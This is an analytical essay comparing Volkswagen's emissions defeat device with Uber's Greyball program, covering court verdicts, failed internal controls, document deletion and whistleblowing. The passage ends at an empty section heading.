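The German charges give different dates for Winterkorn's knowledge. In April 2019, the Braunschweig prosecutors charged him with fraud, alleging that he had known of the manipulation since May 25, 2014, the weekend of the first memo. Five months later they charged him with market manipulation, alleging that he had full knowledge of the problem and its likely financial damage from May 2015. The two dates are compatible, since a manager can know about a defect long before grasping what it might cost. The alleged date therefore depends on exactly what he is supposed to have known.

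Prosecutors in the market manipulation case also charged Hans Dieter Pötsch, the chairman of the Supervisory Board, and Diess, who by then had become chief executive, with telling investors too late. Both denied the charge, and in 2020 the court ended their cases in return for payments totaling €9 million, without finding either man guilty.

Winterkorn has always denied wrongdoing. In January 2017 he told the Bundestag's committee of inquiry that he had learned of the defeat device only in September 2015, and Berlin prosecutors later charged him with lying to the committee. His own trial in Braunschweig began in September 2024. He rejected all criminal responsibility, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselskandal* (2026), but an accident interrupted the trial after a few days of hearings. In July 2025 the court provisionally discontinued the case because he was unfit to stand trial.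 It could resume the case if he recovers, but it is unclear whether that will happen. He has not faced the American charges either, because he lives in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

The argument that Winterkorn knew relies on the memo, the meeting and the importance of diesel to the company's American plans. The argument that he did not know relies on the managers who, as Volkswagen has admitted, were hiding the device. They deceived regulators for over a year and destroyed documents, so they could have deceived their chief executive too. They also had a reason to tell him, because he could share the blame. Their later testimony about him is hard to use, because managers facing prison can gain from naming a superior, while those who remain loyal can gain from protecting one. The allegation that Winterkorn knew is serious, but no court has reached a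 verdict on it.

### Verdicts in Detroit, Munich and Braunschweig

Courts in three cities have convicted nine people who worked for Volkswagen or its subsidiaries. The American figures come from the US Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Volkswagen, 16-CR-20394*. The Braunschweig sentences are not final because all four defendants have appealed.

| Person | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| James Liang | Volkswagen engineer | Detroit, August 2017: 40 months in prison and $200,000 |
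| Oliver Schmidt | Head of Volkswagen's emissions office in Michigan until early 2015 | Detroit, December 2017: 84 months in prison and $400,000 |
| Rupert Stadler | Chief executive of Audi | Munich, June 2023: 21 months, suspended, and €1.1 million |
| Wolfgang Hatz | Former head of engine development at Audi | Munich, June 2023: 24 months, suspended, and €400,000 |
| Giovanni Pamio | Audi engineer | Munich, June 2023: 21 months, suspended, and €50,000 |
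| Jens Hadler | Former head of engine development for the Volkswagen brand | Braunschweig, May 2025: 54 months in prison |
| Hanno Jelden | Manager in charge of developing the software | Braunschweig, May 2025: 31 months in prison |
| A former department head | Exhaust treatment | Braunschweig, May 2025: 22 months, suspended |
| Heinz-Jakob Neusser | Former head of development for the Volkswagen brand | Braunschweig, May 2025: 15 months, suspended |

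Several of the others had been far senior to Schmidt, but he received the longest sentence, mainly because he was caught in the United States. He was arrested there on January 7, 2017, four days before prosecutors announced the indictment of six executives, including him. The other five, among them Hadler and Neusser, lived in Germany. All six were charged with conspiracy, and all but Hadler faced further counts. Schmidt pleaded guilty in August 2017. In a letter to the judge, he wrote that he had followed a script approved by his superiors and an in-house lawyer, which matches Volkswagen's admission that A and D had approved a script. In 2018, Schmidt and Liang both applied to serve the rest of their sentences in Germany.

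Prosecutors in the United States also charged Pamio in July 2017, Winterkorn in 2018 and four more Audi managers in 2019. Of the 13 people they publicly charged, only Liang and Schmidt appeared before an American judge, so the American cases are a poor guide to how responsibility was distributed inside Volkswagen. Prosecutors also charged the Berlin engineering firm IAV, which helped to develop the software. IAV agreed to plead guilty, and the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* with the firm describes its role as minor.

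The sentences in Braunschweig did not follow rank either. Neusser, the most senior of the four, received the lightest sentence, while Hadler, who had run the engine department when the first cars went on sale, received the heaviest. This fits the order of events in the plea, in which Supervisor A arrived in October 2011 and inherited the device from his predecessors. The convicted men see themselves as scapegoats, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Prozess zum VW-Dieselskandal verzögert* (2026). Their complaint has some force while the man who ran the company has no verdict against him, but it does not show that they were innocent.

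Stadler, who sat on the group's Management Board as head of Audi, is the only member of that board to have been convicted. Through his lawyer, he admitted in May 2023 that after the scandal broke in September 2015 he had considered it possible that Audi's cars contained illegal software and had accepted this. The Munich court convicted him of fraud because he let dealers go on selling such cars in Europe. Neither his confession nor the verdict established that he had approved the software or known about it before the scandal broke. Hatz and Pamio, who had worked on the engines, admitted involvement in the manipulation itself.

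### The trials still running

The first Braunschweig trial took almost four years, and four more fraud trials are now under way in the same court. One began in November 2025 and another in April 2026. The fourth trial overall was due to open on November 2, 2026, but one of its three defendants stayed away, citing ill health, and the judge ruled his excuse insufficient. The court issued an arrest warrant for one of the defendants and then lifted it, according to the news report *VW-Dieselprozess* (2026).

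The fifth trial opened on November 24 with six defendants, after the court conditionally dropped the case against a seventh. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen* (2026) calls it the final trial in the affair. Prosecutors accuse the six of knowing about the illegal device and failing in their duty to stop Volkswagen from making and selling the cars. They put the number of cars at more than nine million worldwide. The defendants are presumed innocent. The court has scheduled more than 150 hearing days, up to December 2028.

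Many suspects will never face a verdict. The fourth case originally had 11, and prosecutors dropped the proceedings against eight in return for payments. Ostfriesen-Zeitung, citing the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, reports that one of the eight was a former head of Volkswagen Group of America, who paid €48,500. German law allows cases to end this way without an admission of guilt, so the payments do not show what the eight knew. With these proceedings dropped, the public will hear less evidence about the American subsidiary's management.

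The evidence that the public does hear may be unreliable. The Braunschweig prosecutors have opened 34 cases against people suspected of lying as witnesses about the affair, and one defendant in the fourth trial also faces a charge of false testimony. The judges also have to ask former managers about conversations from as long ago as 2006, which an honest witness could easily have forgotten.

### Who approved Greyball

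The New York Times reported that the legal team that approved Greyball worked under Salle Yoo, Uber's general counsel, and that Ryan Graves, who ran global operations and sat on Uber's board, knew about the program. Neither responded to the newspaper's requests for comment. If the report is correct, a board member knew about Greyball, whereas Volkswagen has not admitted that knowledge of its defeat device went that high. But Volkswagen's admissions come from an agreed statement in a criminal case, while the account of Uber comes from anonymous employees and documents that the newspaper did not publish in full.

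It is also unclear what Uber's lawyers approved. If they reviewed only a tool for protecting drivers, they could fairly say that the business side had misused it. If they approved the tagging of inspectors, they had agreed to deceive officials who were enforcing the law.

Sullivan's ban on using Greyball against regulators suggests that no clear rule against it had existed before. If the original approval had excluded regulators, Uber would have had good reason to say that its employees had broken the rules, and no need to announce a new one. The ban does not prove, however, that the lawyers had considered the question. The playbook also shows that the practice was not the invention of a local team, since Uber's engineers had explained it in writing to general managers in many countries.

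The public evidence about Travis Kalanick's part in Greyball is indirect. The closest to direct evidence is Gore-Coty's leaked email about cardholder details, written two months before the Portland launch. If Kalanick wanted those details to find officials, he was interested in how Uber identified them. But the email is only Gore-Coty's account of what Kalanick wanted.

Kalanick's conduct with other tools makes it more likely that he knew about Greyball. He personally ordered the kill switch in Amsterdam, and the Times reported that he told engineers to hide a forbidden feature from Apple. A chief executive who was involved in such details would probably have heard about a program that protected launches in several countries. Still, no published message shows him ordering or approving the tagging of an inspector, and his spokeswoman has denied that he took part in anything that may have obstructed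 justice. It is reasonable to infer that he knew about Greyball, but this has not been established.

### The federal inquiry into Greyball

In early May 2017, two months after the Times story, Reuters reported that the US Department of Justice had opened a criminal investigation into Greyball. Federal prosecutors in Northern California, where Uber has its headquarters, had told the city of Portland that the company was the subject of an inquiry. Uber had also received a subpoena from a grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears evidence in secret and decides whether to indict. The subpoena asked for documents on how the tool worked and where Uber had used it.

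Prosecutors needed a law that fit the conduct. Peter Henning, a law professor at Wayne State University, told the Times that Greyball might violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, or might amount to obstruction of justice, depending on the location. But the hacking law mainly covers people who break into other people's computers, and Uber was changing what its own app displayed. Obstruction was easier to argue where inspectors were gathering evidence for a particular case, as in Portland. Even there, prosecutors would have had to prove that someone at Uber intended to interfere with the case, and a city inspector's sting might not have counted as the kind of proceeding that federal obstruction law covers.

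The inquiry produced no public charge against Uber or any of its employees, and prosecutors never published their findings. They may have judged the conduct legal, been unable to prove intent, or put their effort into Uber's other legal problems. Greyball therefore has no equivalent of Volkswagen's agreed statement of facts, which dates meetings and describes who approved what. As a result, the public knows much less about Uber's decisions, even though Uber's chief executive left clearer email evidence about the kill switch than Winterkorn left about the diesels.

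In October 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted Sullivan in a case separate from Greyball, for concealing a 2016 data breach from the FTC. The judge later sentenced him to three years of probation.

### Orders, approvals and toleration

Some senior people ordered the deception, some approved what subordinates proposed, and some knew about it and let it continue. The difference affects how much blame they deserve and how easily anyone can prove their involvement.

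Explicit orders are easiest to prove when they survive in writing, as Kalanick's Amsterdam message did. According to Volkswagen's plea, employees in the engine department built the device at the direction of Supervisors B, C and F. No one has produced an order from the Management Board. The board would not have needed to give one, because its goal of selling diesels in the United States already gave managers a strong reason to find a way past the emissions limits, but setting an ambitious sales goal is not an offense.

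Approval tends to leave better evidence of what the approver knew, because subordinates have to explain a proposal before anyone can approve it. B received a briefing in 2006, and A received one in 2012 before he authorized the steering check, so neither could plausibly claim that he didn't understand what he approved. The same would apply to Uber's lawyers if the documents they reviewed became public. Approval can also make subordinates less likely to object again. Volkswagen engineers raised concerns in 2006 and again in 2013, and both times a senior manager responded by authorizing the software.

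Toleration is the hardest to prove because it can consist of doing nothing. Under German law, someone who fails to act is guilty of fraud only if he had a legal duty to prevent the harm, so prosecutors must prove that a manager knew about the device, had a duty to stop it and could have done so. They made this kind of case against Stadler, who confessed, and are making it against the six defendants in the fifth Braunschweig trial. Their fraud charge against Winterkorn relies heavily on his alleged failure to inform the authorities and customers after May 2014. The American indictment goes further, accusing him of agreeing in July 2015 to continue the concealment, but it does not accuse him of commissioning the device in 2006, when he was running Audi and had not yet taken over the group.

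Volkswagen's software also required fewer decisions than Greyball. Supervisor A's approval of the steering check covered every car that later received the software, while Greyball required employees to choose each target. Once a general manager had the tool and the playbook, the manager's staff could tag a local inspector without the general counsel or the chief executive hearing about that inspector.

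## Why internal controls stopped neither program

Engineers who reviewed designs, a quality department, company lawyers, outside suppliers and a Supervisory Board could all have caught Volkswagen's defeat device. People in most of these groups knew about the device, or about the risk of one, before the EPA exposed it in September 2015. Uber had fewer checks, and its legal department, the only one known to have examined Greyball, reportedly approved it.

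### Engineering review

Engineering review is meant to catch designs that fail or break the rules, and Volkswagen's engineers objected to the software in 2006. They took their objection to the head of engine development, who was judging his own project because he also had to deliver the American diesel.

An email from that November suggests how the review had changed. Dieter Mannigel, who worked on software for the American diesels, wrote it to Hanno Jelden, who ran powertrain electronics. The text appears in Hagens Berman's *Court Upholds RICO Charges Against Bosch in VW Dieselgate Dealership Class Action* (2017), a release from the law firm suing Bosch on behalf of Volkswagen dealers. Mannigel reported that a colleague was very skeptical about using the acoustic function in the United States, partly because of the legal liability. If they did use it, it should have "an appearance that won't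 get us in trouble". Mannigel himself thought the software was too easy to find, and that neither the current function nor its planned expansion met the requirement of "nondiscoverability".

Some engineers still hoped to build a legal engine. In February 2007, engineers from Volkswagen and IAV, the Berlin firm that worked on the software, met for two days to discuss whether they could solve their technical problems and meet the American limits. The US Department of Justice's agreement with IAV does not mention anyone from outside engineering at this meeting.

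Volkswagen technicians may also have warned about illegal emissions practices in 2011. According to Fortune (2015), a German newspaper, citing a source on the Supervisory Board, reported that an internal report had described the warning. The source did not explain why nobody acted on it. Volkswagen's guilty plea describes objections in 2006 and again over the steering check, but none in 2011, so this account relies on a single anonymous source.

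### Quality management

Quality management is meant to find out why cars fail after they are sold. Supervisor E, the senior manager for quality and product safety, reported to the head of Quality Management rather than the head of engine development, so he was better placed than the engineers to object. Yet when engineers blamed the defeat device for the exhaust failures of 2012, he encouraged them to keep hiding it.

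The plea does not explain his reasons, but the quality department had an incentive to keep the device. The department had to stop parts from failing, and a more precise device would do that. Removing the device would have left the cars permanently in the clean setting, which the engineers thought was wearing out the parts. Volkswagen would then have had to redesign the hardware, recall the cars and explain why.

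The 2014 briefing on possible fines probably had a similar effect on E. Volkswagen had already sold hundreds of thousands of the cars by then, so the prospect of large fines, which are meant to deter companies from breaking the law, gave him a reason to conceal the device.

### The legal department

Company lawyers are meant to stop illegal plans before anyone carries them out. The Department of Justice mentions no lawyer in its account of the years when Volkswagen designed, approved and extended the device. The lawyer it calls "Attorney A" took over advising on American emissions issues in about May 2015, nine years after the first warning email. The account is incomplete, so a lawyer may have known about the device earlier.

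By late August, Volkswagen was preparing to confess to the regulators. Lawyers at its American subsidiary drafted a litigation hold, an order to employees to preserve any records that a legal case may need. The sequence of events shows how employees in Germany had time to delete theirs:

- **August 26.** The American lawyers sent the text of the hold to Attorney A in Wolfsburg.
- **August 27.** Attorney A met engineers to discuss how the defeat device worked, told them that a hold was imminent and said they should check their documents. Several of them took this to mean that they should delete documents first.
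- **August 28.** The American subsidiary issued its hold.
- **August 31.** Attorney A repeated the advice at a meeting to prepare for the confession. Several people then deleted documents, including supervisors in engine development.
- **September 1.** Volkswagen issued the hold in Germany. At least two employees asked their counterparts at IAV to delete documents as well.

Volkswagen issued its German document hold four days after its American one. According to the plea, about 40 employees deleted files to protect both the company and themselves.

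According to the plea, Attorney A did not explicitly tell anyone to destroy anything. "Check your documents" can be innocent advice, but Attorney A gave it twice, just before a hold, to people who had reason to fear what was in their files. Even people who had never met Attorney A heard that a company lawyer had recommended deletion. Employees normally rely on the legal department to tell them what the law allows, so the rumor probably made the deletions seem authorized.

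The deletions led to a charge of obstruction of justice, one of the three felonies in Volkswagen's plea. *Volkswagen's Dieselgate Scandal Just Got Bigger* (Smith, 2016) reports that Daniel Donovan, who worked for Volkswagen's US operations, claimed the company had fired him after he warned IT staff against destroying evidence. He later withdrew his lawsuit, so no court tested the claim.

### Compliance and internal audit

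Compliance staff and internal auditors are supposed to look for misconduct in departments whose goals they do not share. Volkswagen's agreed statement of facts, which covers nearly a decade, does not describe either group examining the engine software.

Other evidence suggests that this is a real gap, though it could be an omission. Volkswagen created a Management Board seat for legal and compliance matters only after the scandal. In 2018, according to Volkswagen's announcement, prosecutors in Braunschweig found that the company had breached its duty to monitor its Powertrain Development department, and they ordered it to pay €1 billion. Of this, €5 million was a penalty, the legal maximum, and the other €995 million was profit they took back. Volkswagen accepted the order.

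An ordinary audit might have missed Volkswagen's defeat device. An auditor who checked the paperwork would have found a documented "acoustic function" that the responsible managers had approved. Finding out what the function did required people who could read engine calibrations, and they worked in the department under review or for its suppliers.

### What Bosch knew

Bosch, which made the engine computers, understood the software and did not answer to Volkswagen's managers, though it was not a formal control on the company. In September 2015, the German newspaper Bild am Sonntag reported that Volkswagen's internal investigators had found a 2007 letter in which Bosch warned the company not to use the software in regular operation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Volkswagen said to be warned years ago about illegal emissions tricks* (2015). Bild am Sonntag did not say how it knew about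 the letter.

In a court filing, lawyers for American car owners said Bosch had emailed Volkswagen in June 2008 to demand an indemnity, a promise to cover any liability Bosch might face over the software. They said Volkswagen refused and Bosch kept developing the software. Bosch's lawyers had already called the claims against it "wild and unfounded", Fortune (2016) reports.

If both documents are genuine, Bosch saw the legal danger early and tried to protect itself. A warning could have worked as a check if Bosch had then refused to supply the function or told a regulator. Asking for an indemnity left the cars unchanged and dealt only with who would pay if regulators found out.

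The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Abatement, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against Bosch, alleges that Bosch understood its software would likely be used illegally but took the position that it could not be liable as long as its customer was responsible for the final calibration. Bosch wrote the code and Volkswagen set the constants, so each could treat the legal question as the other's problem. California also alleges that Bosch agreed to remove references to the devices from its formal documentation for Volkswagen's cars. According to the complaint, Bosch employees did object to some functions supplied to another customer, Fiat Chrysler. They told colleagues, managers and Fiat Chrysler's staff that these functions were illegal or needed disclosure, but Bosch kept supplying them.

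Bosch also had a financial stake in selling diesel technology to Americans, so it promoted the same cars. When the 2009 Jetta won a Green Car of the Year award, Volkswagen reviewed and approved Bosch's press releases, according to California. That April, Bosch held a two-day event in Sacramento called California Diesel Days, with the Jetta as a demonstration car.

The courts have not settled how much Bosch's leaders knew. In 2017, the federal judge Charles Breyer read Mannigel's email as a sign that Bosch was a "strategic partner in the scheme", but he was deciding only whether the dealers' lawsuit could go ahead. The *VW Bosch Final Approval Order*, in which a court approved Bosch's settlement with car owners, records that the company still denied wrongdoing. In 2019, prosecutors in Stuttgart fined Bosch more than €88 million for negligently failing to supervise its staff, but said they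 believed the initiative had come from the carmakers' employees, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). Bosch did not appeal. The fine supports the view that Bosch failed to control its engineers, a lesser charge than joining the fraud.

### IAV's dependence on Volkswagen

IAV was even less able to act as an outside check, because Volkswagen owned half of it and was its largest customer. In November 2006, a Volkswagen employee asked an IAV engineer to help design the defeat device. The engineer agreed and had written the documentation for the software change by November 10. Engineers from both companies later traveled to the United States together to test the software.

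An IAV manager learned the software's purpose by 2008. His employees gave him a detailed summary, which he used in a meeting with a Volkswagen manager, who approved the software. The IAV manager then ordered his staff to route Volkswagen's requests about it through him, so every request went to someone who had already decided to continue.

IAV admitted all this when it pleaded guilty. In its announcement, IAV (2018) stressed that the Department of Justice had described its role as minor. That fairly describes its share of the decisions, but the software it helped build went into about 335,000 cars.

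### The Supervisory Board

Volkswagen's Supervisory Board was meant to catch misconduct by the Management Board, and it answered to the shareholders and employees who elected it. There is no public evidence that its members knew about the defeat device before September 2015.

Volkswagen's investigation after the scandal had a weakness similar to the one in engineering review. The company hired the law firm Jones Day, which was to report to a small board committee headed by Hans Dieter Pötsch, who had been on the Management Board throughout the years Volkswagen sold the cars in the United States. Smith reports that in November 2016 prosecutors added Pötsch to their inquiry into whether Volkswagen had misled investors. Volkswagen had promised to publish some findings by its annual meeting that May, but then withheld them, saying that publication would prejudice the official investigations.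 That concern was reasonable, but without the findings outsiders could not judge whether Pötsch's position had affected Jones Day's investigation.

### Uber's lawyers and directors

Uber's lawyers became involved much earlier than Volkswagen's and, according to The New York Times, approved Greyball. Lawyers reviewing a plan normally ask whether a law forbids it and how much the company could lose. Portland did not expressly ban blocking inspectors when Uber launched there, so a lawyer could have considered Greyball defensible without asking whether Uber would be willing to tell the city about it.

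Uber's lawyers also took part in the operations they might have reviewed. One legal executive ordered the kill switch in Paris, and Travis Kalanick's spokeswoman later defended the switch by citing legal approval.

There is little sign of any other check on Greyball. The Times did not report a review by a compliance officer or an auditor. A review could have gone unreported, but Uber had a poor record on a related control, its short-lived monitoring of employees' access to customer data.

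Uber's board was not independent of Greyball, because Ryan Graves sat on it while running the operations that used the software. If the other directors relied on him for information about those operations, they were relying on one of the people they were supposed to oversee.

### A few rogue engineers

Volkswagen at first said that a few people had acted on their own. In October 2015, Michael Horn, the head of its American operations, told a congressional committee that a small group had decided to install the defeat devices and that it was not a corporate decision. Within days, the magazine Der Spiegel described Jones Day's first findings, citing company sources who said that at least 30 people were involved, according to *“Dozens” of managers implicated in Volkswagen scandal* (Smith, 2015).

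That explanation fits the later record badly. Volkswagen admitted that six supervisors took part, and Audi's engineers built a separate device for the larger engines. Bild am Sonntag published what it said were minutes of a February 2013 meeting about a different Audi program, which lowered carbon dioxide readings in tests. In them, Axel Eiser, Audi's head of powertrains, allegedly asked for software that would always be active on the dynamometer but almost never when a customer was driving. If the minutes are genuine, a senior manager was willing to ask for cheating software in a meeting where minutes were taken.

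Whether Volkswagen's engineers were rogue employees depends less on how many were involved than on whether they had permission. They repeatedly asked the heads of their department for permission and received it. A narrower version of Horn's claim, that the Management Board did not order the software, could still be true, because Volkswagen has never admitted that the board ordered it and no court has found that it did.

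### Board structure and ownership

In *The Bug at Volkswagen* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016), Charles Elson, Craig Ferrere and Nicholas Goossen blame the composition of the Supervisory Board. They argue that companies with many small shareholders often have weak oversight because no owner has enough at stake to watch the managers. But at Volkswagen, the Porsche and Piëch families, the state of Lower Saxony and a Qatari fund together held 59.3 percent of the equity, so these owners should have watched closely.

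Their answer is that the most powerful members of the board wanted growth more than profit, for different reasons:

- **The workers** held 10 of the 20 seats under the German system of co-determination, and growth meant jobs. The board also had to oversee managers who supervised the workforce, so the workers' representatives were partly monitoring the people who monitored them.
- **Lower Saxony** appointed two members and wanted jobs for its voters. It held 20 percent of the votes with only 12.4 percent of the equity.
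- **The families** held five seats and 50.7 percent of the votes with 31.5 percent of the equity. Ferdinand Piëch, who chaired the board until 2015, wanted to build the world's largest carmaker, according to commentators whom the article cites.

Workers and the state of Lower Saxony held 12 of the 20 seats on Volkswagen's supervisory board. Piëch owned only 10 percent of the holding company through which the families held their shares, so he lost about €3 through it for every €100 Volkswagen lost. Elson, Ferrere and Goossen argue that effective oversight needs some distrust between a board, its managers and its workers, and that a shared desire for growth had removed that distrust at Volkswagen.

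In 2015, Ferdinand Piëch, the chairman of Volkswagen's supervisory board, tried to remove Martin Winterkorn as chief executive. Piëch's cousin Wolfgang Porsche supported Winterkorn, as did the premier of Lower Saxony and the head of the works council, which represents employees. Piëch had to resign. The board was therefore capable of a fierce dispute over the chief executive, but this one concerned the company's performance and took place while Volkswagen's employees were misleading regulators about the diesels.

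Others doubt that the German model was at fault. A commentary from ECGI, a corporate governance research network, argues that the general idea of running a company for its employees and other stakeholders as well as its shareholders had little to do with the scandal. It blames aggressive expansion, a hierarchical culture and a tight group of family and state shareholders. A qualified defense of Volkswagen's insider system in openDemocracy conceded that the company's ownership was an outside investor's "worst nightmare" and that observers called the union's role "co-management".

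The criticism of co-determination is the weakest part of Elson and his colleagues' case. The plea contains no indication that workers' representatives knew about the device or protected the people responsible. General Motors cheated on emissions with its Cadillacs in the 1990s without German-style worker representation, and Uber had no workers on its board either. The argument about owners who value size over profit is more plausible, and it also fits Uber, where Kalanick had great influence and wanted to expand quickly. But it only explains why a board might not have looked for misconduct. The managers had deceived regulators for years without needing the board's help.

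### Impossible targets and fear

Pressure to meet a target better explains why the fraud began, since cheating let managers in engine development report success on both American sales and emissions limits. But many companies set ambitious targets without breaking the law, so a target alone cannot explain why nobody stopped the managers.

Fear of superiors may explain part of this, since ECGI and others describe Volkswagen as hierarchical. Engineers did object in 2006 and question the steering check later, so fear would more easily explain why they did not go over their department head once he had ruled against them. That ruling, like the later ones, came from a manager who was responsible for the target. Uber's employees worked under similar pressure to launch in new cities, and their lawyers and operations chief worked for the chief executive who wanted the launches. Neither company is known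 to have sent the question to anyone with no stake in the product's success.

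## Why Volkswagen's employees stayed silent and Uber's leaked

Employees whose managers overrule their objections can still go to a regulator or a reporter. No one at Volkswagen is publicly known to have done so for more than nine years after the first warning email in May 2006. Then, in August 2015, one employee disobeyed a script and told Californian regulators that the cars behaved differently on the road. At Uber, four current and former employees described Greyball to The New York Times about 27 months after the company used it in Portland.

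### How many people knew

Nobody has published a full count of the people who knew about Volkswagen's defeat device. The partial counts overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once.

| Group | Number | Why the count is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors who took part, according to the guilty plea | 6 | It covers only senior staff |
| Employees Volkswagen had fired, suspended or disciplined by January 2017 | 17 | Some had only failed to supervise others |
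| Volkswagen and Audi employees who deleted files in 2015 | About 40 | Some may have learned of the device only that summer |
| Employees who came forward under the 2015 amnesty | About 50 | Some may have known only about other emissions problems |
| People indicted in Braunschweig and still awaiting trial in May 2025 | 31 | Prosecutors had not yet proved the charges |

The figures for discipline and deletion come from the Department of Justice, and the number awaiting trial comes from Claims Journal (2025). Together they suggest that at least several dozen people knew, not counting those at Bosch and IAV. According to Anchorage Daily News' *Volkswagen, offering amnesty, asks workers to come forward on emissions cheating* (2015), people familiar with Volkswagen's internal investigation thought that a substantial number had helped create and install the software, and that a larger group had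 known and done nothing.

The only count for Uber comes from The New York Times, which reported in 2017 that at least 50 people inside the company knew about Greyball. The number may have been much higher, because general managers in more than a dozen countries had the playbook.

A secret is harder to keep the more people know it and the longer they have to keep it. Suppose 40 people at Volkswagen knew for nine years, which is probably too many for the early years. That makes 360 person-years of knowledge. If each insider had the same independent chance *p* of telling an outsider in any year, the chance that nobody told would be (1 − *p*)^360, which is above 50 percent only if *p* is below about 0.2 percent. Uber would have needed 160 insiders over its 27 months to reach 360 person-years. The number of insiders could therefore explain the difference only if Greyball had many more than 160.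 That is possible but unproven, since the reported minimum of 50 gives only about 110 person-years.

The assumption that employees decided independently whether to speak up is also doubtful. Volkswagen's engineers could see their colleagues keeping quiet, and each person's silence made it easier for the next to stay silent.

### What the objectors did

Volkswagen's engineers dissented, but only inside their own department. Their clearest objection came in the fall of 2006, when they questioned whether it was proper to use the device. The disagreements of 2007 are weaker evidence of dissent, because they grew out of technical problems and the Department of Justice describes them as disputes over the direction of the project. By 2013 the cars had been on sale for years, and the employees who worried about the steering check asked a supervisor only whether to improve the device.

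Each time, the engineers asked a manager to decide and accepted the decision, as engineers normally do in technical disputes. A regulator would never hear of an objection made this way.

Volkswagen employees could also bring concerns to an ombudsman's office, but no published evidence shows that anyone used it to report the device. The company reorganized its whistleblower system after the scandal, and the Department of Justice considered this, among other improvements, when it agreed to the fine.

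### The amnesty of November 2015

By November 2015, the public knew about the defeat device, but Volkswagen had not explained who was responsible. German media reported that employees were reluctant to talk to the company's investigators. On November 12, Herbert Diess, the head of the Volkswagen brand, offered employees an amnesty in a letter. Anyone who provided information by November 30 would not lose their job or face a claim for damages.

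The offer had important limits, as Anchorage Daily News reported:

- It covered only workers under collective bargaining agreements, so it excluded top management.
- Volkswagen could still move informants to other jobs or change their responsibilities.
- The company could not protect anyone from prosecution. It promised only to tell the authorities that the employee had cooperated.

The German engineering company Siemens made a similar offer in 2008, during a bribery investigation, and dozens of employees responded. Alexandra Wrage, the president of Trace International, which advises companies on compliance, said such a program could work well after a long period of secrecy or fear, but that it was a "tacit admission" that the usual reporting channels had failed.

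About 50 Volkswagen employees had come forward by the deadline, according to a company spokesman cited in IndustryWeek's *VW* (2015). The amnesty removed much of the risk to their jobs but none of the criminal risk, so the response suggests that fear of dismissal had kept some people quiet. The amnesty may not fully explain the response, though, because the secret was already out. An employee who spoke in November 2015 was no longer exposing the company, and staying silent had become riskier because a colleague might speak first.

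Before the amnesty, one engineer had reported a different deception. Fortune's *Volkswagen Engineers Admit to Emissions Cheating* (2015) cites a Bild am Sonntag report that engineers had manipulated carbon dioxide tests from 2013 until the spring of 2015. They overinflated the tires and mixed diesel into the engine oil to reduce fuel use. Martin Winterkorn had announced in 2012 that Volkswagen would cut its carbon dioxide emissions by 30 percent by 2015, and the engineers reportedly did not dare to tell him how difficult that would be. At the end of October 2015, about a month after Winterkorn resigned, an engineer in research and development told superiors what had happened. Volkswagen kept the engineer on, and the newspaper quoted a person in top management as saying, "We can't punish someone who has taken such a brave step."

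This case allows a comparison of Volkswagen at two points in 2015. Between the spring and October, labor law and the engineer's chances of finding another job hardly changed, but the chief executive left and the diesel scandal made the company much more interested in hearing about cheating. If the newspaper's account is right, those changes were enough to make one person speak, though only to superiors.

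### Uber's disclosures

Uber's first major disclosure of 2017 was about its handling of sexual harassment, not its software. In February, Susan Fowler, an engineer who had recently left the company, published a blog post titled "Reflecting On One Very, Very Strange Year At Uber". She wrote that her manager had made sexual advances over the company chat on her first day. She sent screenshots to human resources, which replied that he was a "high performer" and that punishing him for a first offense would be unfair, according to Tech Worker Handbook's *Susan Fowler*. Another manager quietly changed a good performance review to a bad one to stop her moving to a better team, according to MPR News' *Uber whistleblower takes on Silicon Valley, armed with Stoic philosophy* (2020).

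Fowler's post was one cause of Travis Kalanick's fall, and MPR News credits it with the reckoning that brought him down, but investors forced him out four months later, after several other scandals. The Times published its Greyball story within two weeks of the post, and over the following ten months reporters also learned about the iPhone fingerprinting, Hell and Ripley. Fowler may have encouraged others to talk, since she had criticized Uber under her own name and many people had believed her. But reporters were also looking harder for stories about Uber, and none of the published accounts shows that her post persuaded a particular source.

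Richard Jacobs, a former manager in Uber's security department, took his allegations to Uber's leaders, not the press, when he resigned by email on April 14, 2017. On May 5 his lawyer sent Angela Padilla, a senior lawyer at Uber, a 37-page letter marked as a confidential settlement communication. The lawyer alleged that Uber communicated covertly to avoid having to produce evidence in lawsuits, and that it gathered competitors' trade secrets, according to Axios' *Here's the ex-Uber employee's letter that delayed the Waymo trial* (2017). Fortune (2017) reported that Uber paid Jacobs $4.5 million to settle his claims, help investigate them and not disparage the company in public.

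The letter became public through an unrelated lawsuit in which Waymo, the self-driving car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was suing Uber over trade secrets. In November 2017, federal prosecutors told Judge William Alsup about the letter. It had not surfaced during months of "grueling discovery", the process in which each side must hand over relevant evidence (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2018). Alsup postponed the trial and held a two-day hearing. A court-appointed official later concluded that Uber should have given Waymo the letter, though not the resignation email or the settlement. The court unsealed the letter on December 15 (U.S. District Court, 2017).

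In court, Jacobs backed away from the claim that he knew of Uber using covert tactics to steal Waymo's trade secrets. A senior Uber lawyer called the letter an attempt at "extortion". Fortune left open whether Jacobs was a disgruntled employee, a whistleblower or something in between. The letter is therefore weaker evidence than Uber's internal messages. The settlement shows that an insider's complaint can end in a private payment instead of a public disclosure.

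Those internal messages came mainly from Mark MacGann, who had lobbied governments in Europe, the Middle East and Africa for Uber until 2016. In July 2022 he identified himself to the Guardian as the source of the Uber Files, a leak of more than 124,000 documents. He said that Uber had knowingly broken the law in dozens of countries and misled people about how much its drivers would benefit, and he acknowledged his own part. MacGann had also been in a legal dispute with Uber over his pay, which ended in a settlement. His motives may have been mixed, but the documents can be checked independently of his account.

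All three had left Uber or were leaving when they made their allegations, and each had a personal grievance against the company. None of them revealed Greyball. Anonymous sources did, by speaking to the Times.

### Explanations for the difference

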